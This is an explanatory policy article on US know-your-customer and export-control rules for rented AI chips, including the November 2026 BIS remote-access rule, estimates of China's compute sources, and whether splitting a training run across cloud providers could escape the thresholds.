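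Under such a scheme, a cloud provider first identifies the customer and its owners, tracing shareholders up to the ultimate parent. It then tracks the customer's compute use and looks for signs of a large training run. If use passes a government-set threshold, the provider reports the customer. If the customer is on a prohibited list or lacks a licence, the provider refuses the job or cuts it off.

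The provider can do the monitoring step without reading the customer's data, as Heim, Egan and colleagues explained in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). For billing and maintenance, a provider already knows how many chips a customer has, for how long, and how heavily they are used. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate of the total number of operations. The pattern of activity also helps to distinguish training from inference. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with heavy traffic among them, while the load from inference rises and falls with the number of users.

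### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 rule

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer whose job could train a large AI model with the potential for malicious cyber activity. A year later President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the reporting duty. In 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* was still calling on Commerce to implement the proposal.

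Commerce relied on guidance in the meantime. In May 2025 it warned that exporting chips to a foreign cloud company could require a licence if the exporter knew the company would use them to train models for Chinese customers in support of weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In June 2026 it reminded exporters that chips for a Chinese-headquartered company need a licence even if shipped to another country. Existing data centres could carry on for the time being, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

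Congress tried to deal with rentals more directly. In December 2025, Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons introduced a Senate version of the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which would let Commerce control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The existing law doesn't explicitly mention remote access, according to the sponsors in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). The House passed its own version on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. That bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and has not advanced, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*.

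A weaker bill followed on June 26. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Privacy law limits what American providers can tell the government about their customers, which may be why the sponsors thought companies needed permission. But a provider will probably lose any customer it reports, so a voluntary scheme is likely to produce few reports.

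The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a rule without waiting for Congress. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). BIS will decide on licence applications case by case. Data centres, foundries and chip exporters must look into their customers' direct and indirect owners.

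If a data centre obtains its chips for some other purpose and later takes on Chinese customers, the rule also requires its owner or operator to apply for a licence. Providers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security says those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions".

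That penalty matters much less to a provider that already has all the American chips it needs, or that plans to buy from Huawei, than to one that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips. BIS has other sanctions, including the Entity List, and threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged. Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion have an obvious defence.

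### Which providers the rules reach

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. According to Epoch AI, every hyperscaler except Meta rents out part of its compute. The new rule applies to their data centres abroad but probably not to those in the United States, because the chips there never leave the country. The 2024 proposal would have directly covered foreign customers of the US data centres, and the Remote Access Security Act could allow Commerce to cover them.

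This gap matters most for captive chips such as Amazon's Trainium, because customer checks are the main way to control who uses them. Amazon keeps many of its Trainium chips in the United States.

Neoclouds are smaller and more numerous than hyperscalers, but the rule treats their overseas sites the same way. In the five countries that BIS singled out for their diversion risk, a foreign-owned neocloud also needs a licence to obtain advanced chips, so BIS can ask about its customers before the chips arrive. ChinaTalk describes Chinese access to neoclouds as the least understood part of the market. It reports many accounts of Chinese customers persistently asking for capacity, but doesn't establish how many providers agreed.

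Resellers rent chips from one company and rent them out to another. BIS anticipated this by covering "direct or indirect" access, but the licence requirement depends on what the exporter or operator knows. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a provider can't avoid the requirement just by not asking. A reseller can still deceive the provider by naming a false customer, and each extra reseller in the chain makes this easier. The 2024 proposal addressed this by making American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks.

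Marketplaces such as Vast.ai list spare chips from many owners, some with only a few machines. The rule's threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A marketplace that only introduces buyers to owners probably doesn't link their sites in this sense. If so, a Chinese customer could rent 100 H100s at each of 50 sites, more than six times the threshold in total, without crossing it at any one site. A KYC duty on the marketplace would close this gap, because the marketplace takes the bookings and can add up each customer's total.

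The rule can cover providers outside the United States because it applies to the chips wherever they are. A Japanese company that rents out Nvidia GPUs is covered even if the GPUs sit inside Japanese-made servers. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has ruled out the usual exemption for foreign goods with only a small share of American content.

BIS also claims authority over Huawei's Ascend chips, but a cloud company in China that rents them out and buys nothing American has little reason to apply for a licence or tell the US government who its customers are. US customer checks don't reach this compute, and portable software makes it usable for more developers.

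### Chinese developers' rentals abroad

In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips have a combined TPP of about 540 million, which is 45 times the threshold BIS set eleven months later. Their combined peak computing power equals that of roughly 34,000 H100s.

Carnegie also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries. The Wall Street Journal has reported that ByteDance uses Nvidia chips through a company called Aolani Cloud. ByteDance also has a large project with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, which ChinaTalk treats as the biggest uncertainty in its count of rented chips. The Straits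 Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in the smuggling dispute, was involved in about $13.3 billion of computing deals in 2024 and 2025, and that Alibaba's Singapore unit was frequently a party to them.

A week before the rule took effect, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to book capacity because they feared the Remote Access Security Act might end these arrangements. Carnegie found that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia had signed contracts for five to seven years. Unless BIS grants licences, providers will have to choose by the February deadline between breaking those contracts and risking their supply of new American chips.

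### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese companies could use by early 2026. It counted chips that appeared in sales figures or company reports. For smuggled and rented compute, it ran simulations that drew each uncertain quantity 200,000 times from a range of plausible values.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
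| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | 16% |
| Rented chips outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

The total is about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed compute, and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes second with 70,500 H100-equivalents. H20s make up almost half of the legally imported compute.

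Rented chips form the largest group, but the estimate for them is one of the least certain. It adds known projects, most of them in Southeast Asia, to ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier is largely a judgement. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

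King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated a lower limit of 670,000 H100-equivalents from press reports of actual deals. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 and removed sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which left 16 million. Subtracting what American frontier developers use left 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers reduced this to 9 million. That is the most Chinese companies could conceivably rent, and King thinks the real figure is probably close to the lower limit.

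Smuggling estimates also vary. The median of 660,000 used earlier comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts it at about a third of China's compute. That share seems to leave out rented chips. Using Epoch AI's figure in ChinaTalk's table raises the total to about 3.05 million, of which 22% are smuggled and 34% rented.

Two cross-checks support the total. Corvino's companion article for ChinaTalk estimated it from what Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after they had finished, though Corvino warns that their errors may happen to cancel out. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech in which the country's AI compute was given as 1.59 million petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations,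 it equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates for chips inside China.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Those delays would make it hard to combine a cluster in Johor with one in Tokyo, but they don't prevent training within Johor, where the chips exchange data with one another and the developer in Beijing only sends instructions and collects results. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models in Southeast Asia already, so rented chips may be more useful for training than their share suggests. Some of them are recent chips, and the provider can get Nvidia's support, which a smuggler can't.

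If the new rule ended all of these rentals, Chinese companies would lose about 36% of their compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. At that rate, Huawei would need 14 months to replace the lost compute, and its output already has other buyers. Here a KYC rule could have a larger effect than another year of chip controls because Chinese alternatives are lacking.

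### One training run split among four providers

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^25 operations, about as many as Meituan used for LongCat-2.0. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that peak, the run takes

10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

or about 7 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 3,250 chips.

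If a customer rents about 3,250 H100s in equal shares from four providers, each provider supplies about 813. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the customer pays each provider $3.5 million over three months, which makes it a good but unremarkable account. Each provider can calculate that its chips performed about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. If the law required a report at 10^25 operations, none of the four would have to file one.

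The November rule would work slightly better, because its threshold applies to capacity. A group of 813 H100s has a TPP of 12.9 million, just over the limit. But a developer who knew this could rent 750 chips from each provider instead, with a TPP of 11.9 million per site, and finish in 98 days. The run would take a week longer, but all four sites would be below the threshold, provided they had no other Chinese customers whose use counted towards it. Even a single site just under the limit could complete the run in about 13 months.

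However, the developer would struggle to coordinate the four sites, because they have to combine their gradients after each step of pre-training. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, the gradients total 200 gigabytes. If a step covers 16 million tokens, the 3,250 chips need about 7.5 seconds to compute it. Sending the gradients over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes at least another 16 seconds. The chips would be idle two-thirds of the time, and the run would last more than nine months.

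Exchanging results only once every 100 steps would reduce the idle time to about 2%, but this would be risky for a model ten times as large as those start-ups have trained this way. A developer who can get 3,250 chips in one place will therefore prefer to do so.

The exchanges also create network traffic that could be noticed. If the sites made an exchange after every step, each would send more than 700 terabytes a day to its competitors' data centres. If they made one every 100 steps, the traffic would fall to about 23 terabytes a day, which would be much easier to overlook. The provision on linked data centres might cover such an arrangement if someone noticed it, but Morrison Foerster discusses that provision mainly as an issue for operators with several sites. It is unclear who would have to apply when four unrelated companies each host part of a job that only the customer can see as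 a whole.

Inference has none of these difficulties because each copy of a model works alone. The same 3,250 chips could be about 400 separate eight-GPU servers, each rented from a different company, and no provider would see anything unusual. Reinforcement learning falls in between, since servers in many places can generate the answers as long as they regularly receive updated weights from a central site.

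A developer could also easily split the experiments that come before the final run across small rentals, because the experiments don't need to exchange data with each other, and keep its own cluster for pre-training. Customer checks with a high threshold would then miss most of the rented compute that went into the model, even though they had not missed any large run.

### Adding up use across chip brands

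A government agency could detect the split run if all four providers reported the same customer to it, as banks report suspicious payments to one central office. The agency would need to recognise four subsidiaries with different names as parts of one company, which is the purpose of tracing ownership up to the ultimate parent. It would also need a common unit. Suppose each provider used a different company's chips. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, each would need the following to complete its quarter of the run in 90 days:

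| Chip | Peak 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Number of chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 813 | 1.76 million |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 615 | 1.33 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,205 | 2.60 million |
| Google TPUv7 | 2,307 | 348 | 0.75 million |

All four groups of chips do the same amount of work, but measured in chip-hours, the Trainium2 customer appears to use more than three times as much compute as the TPU customer. Converting to TPP, as the November rule already does, solves that problem because each group comes to about 12.9 million.

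TPP measures a chip's peak performance, so it can't correct for differences in software. If a developer reaches 50% utilization on TPUs and 30% on a chip it has just started using, the same TPP produces 67% more useful work on the TPUs. Number formats create a larger error. DeepSeek did much of its V3 training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. If that doubled the speed of the whole run, each provider would need to supply only about 400 H100s. Each provider's chips would have a combined TPP of 6.4 million, little more than half the threshold.

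A developer is unlikely to split one pre-training run over four brands of chip. Each brand would need its own kernels, small differences in rounding would accumulate, and the faster chips would sit idle until the slowest finished. Hardware diversity matters more when estimating a developer's total compute use. A company might pre-train on Nvidia's chips, generate answers for reinforcement learning on TPUs and serve users on Trainium. An agency that counted only Nvidia's chips could badly underestimate the company's total.

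### Privacy and the cost of checking

Customers have good reasons to keep their cloud use private. A competitor could infer from a record of how many chips a company rents, and when, that a new model is coming. Foreign governments may not want the US government to have such records about their firms. ChinaTalk supports KYC rules but calls on lawyers and policymakers to look for ways to get the information without invading customers' privacy or exposing cloud companies to excessive liability.

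The November rule makes this harder by exempting commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could plausibly claim that a large cluster serves this purpose. To check the claim, a provider has to know what the chips are computing as well as who is using them. Distinguishing training from inference isn't enough, because companies also train recommender systems, and a customer can change from one use to another overnight. The provider would have to inspect the customer's software, demand some form of attestation or trust the customer's claim.

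The direct cost of checking depends mostly on how many customers the rule covers. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer that rents 760 H100s all year pays about $13 million. A provider will already have met such a customer, checked its credit and negotiated a contract, so asking a few more questions about its owners adds little cost. The 2024 proposal would have been more burdensome because it covered all foreign customers, including a student who rents one GPU for an afternoon. But a provider that checks only large accounts may miss a company that divides its use among twenty small accounts. A sensible compromise would be to collect basic details from everyone and investigate ownership only when accounts linked by payment, address or traffic together rent a large amount of compute.

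The checks will probably cost more in lost business than in paperwork. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reported that potential US restrictions could expose weaknesses in Malaysia's data centre boom, particularly in projects that depend on Chinese demand. American cloud companies are also at risk, since Carnegie puts their investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion.

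The US also loses strategic leverage when customers move to Chinese clouds. The Biden administration's diffusion rule used the cloud to keep foreign demand for compute where the US could influence it. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) notes that countries could get around their import caps by working with cloud companies vetted by the US government. If a Chinese developer moves from one of these companies to a Chinese cloud, Washington loses both information about the developer and the ability to cut off its access, though the shortage of Ascend chips limits how many developers can move for now.

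### Large runs and large sites

Supporters of customer checks can reply that a fragmented market matters little for the largest models. A training run the size of xAI's Grok 4, with 5 × 10^26 operations, would need about 160,000 H100s for 90 days under the same assumptions, drawing about 200 megawatts before cooling. Keeping every site below the November threshold would require splitting the chips among more than 200 data centres, all exchanging gradients. Few companies can offer that much compute in one place, so a regulator could detect a frontier run by dealing with perhaps a dozen providers, whatever brand of chip they use.

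This is a good argument about frontier training, but Meituan came within several months of the American frontier, by its own scores, with 10^25 operations. A run of that size needs only about 4 megawatts of H100s, which many neoclouds could supply from a small part of one building. As algorithms improve, runs small enough to hide will also produce more capable models.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these runs but would also mean checking more ordinary customers. Faster chips will have a similar effect if BIS doesn't change the threshold. The limit of 12 million TPP corresponds to 760 H100s but only about 330 B200s, which is fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.
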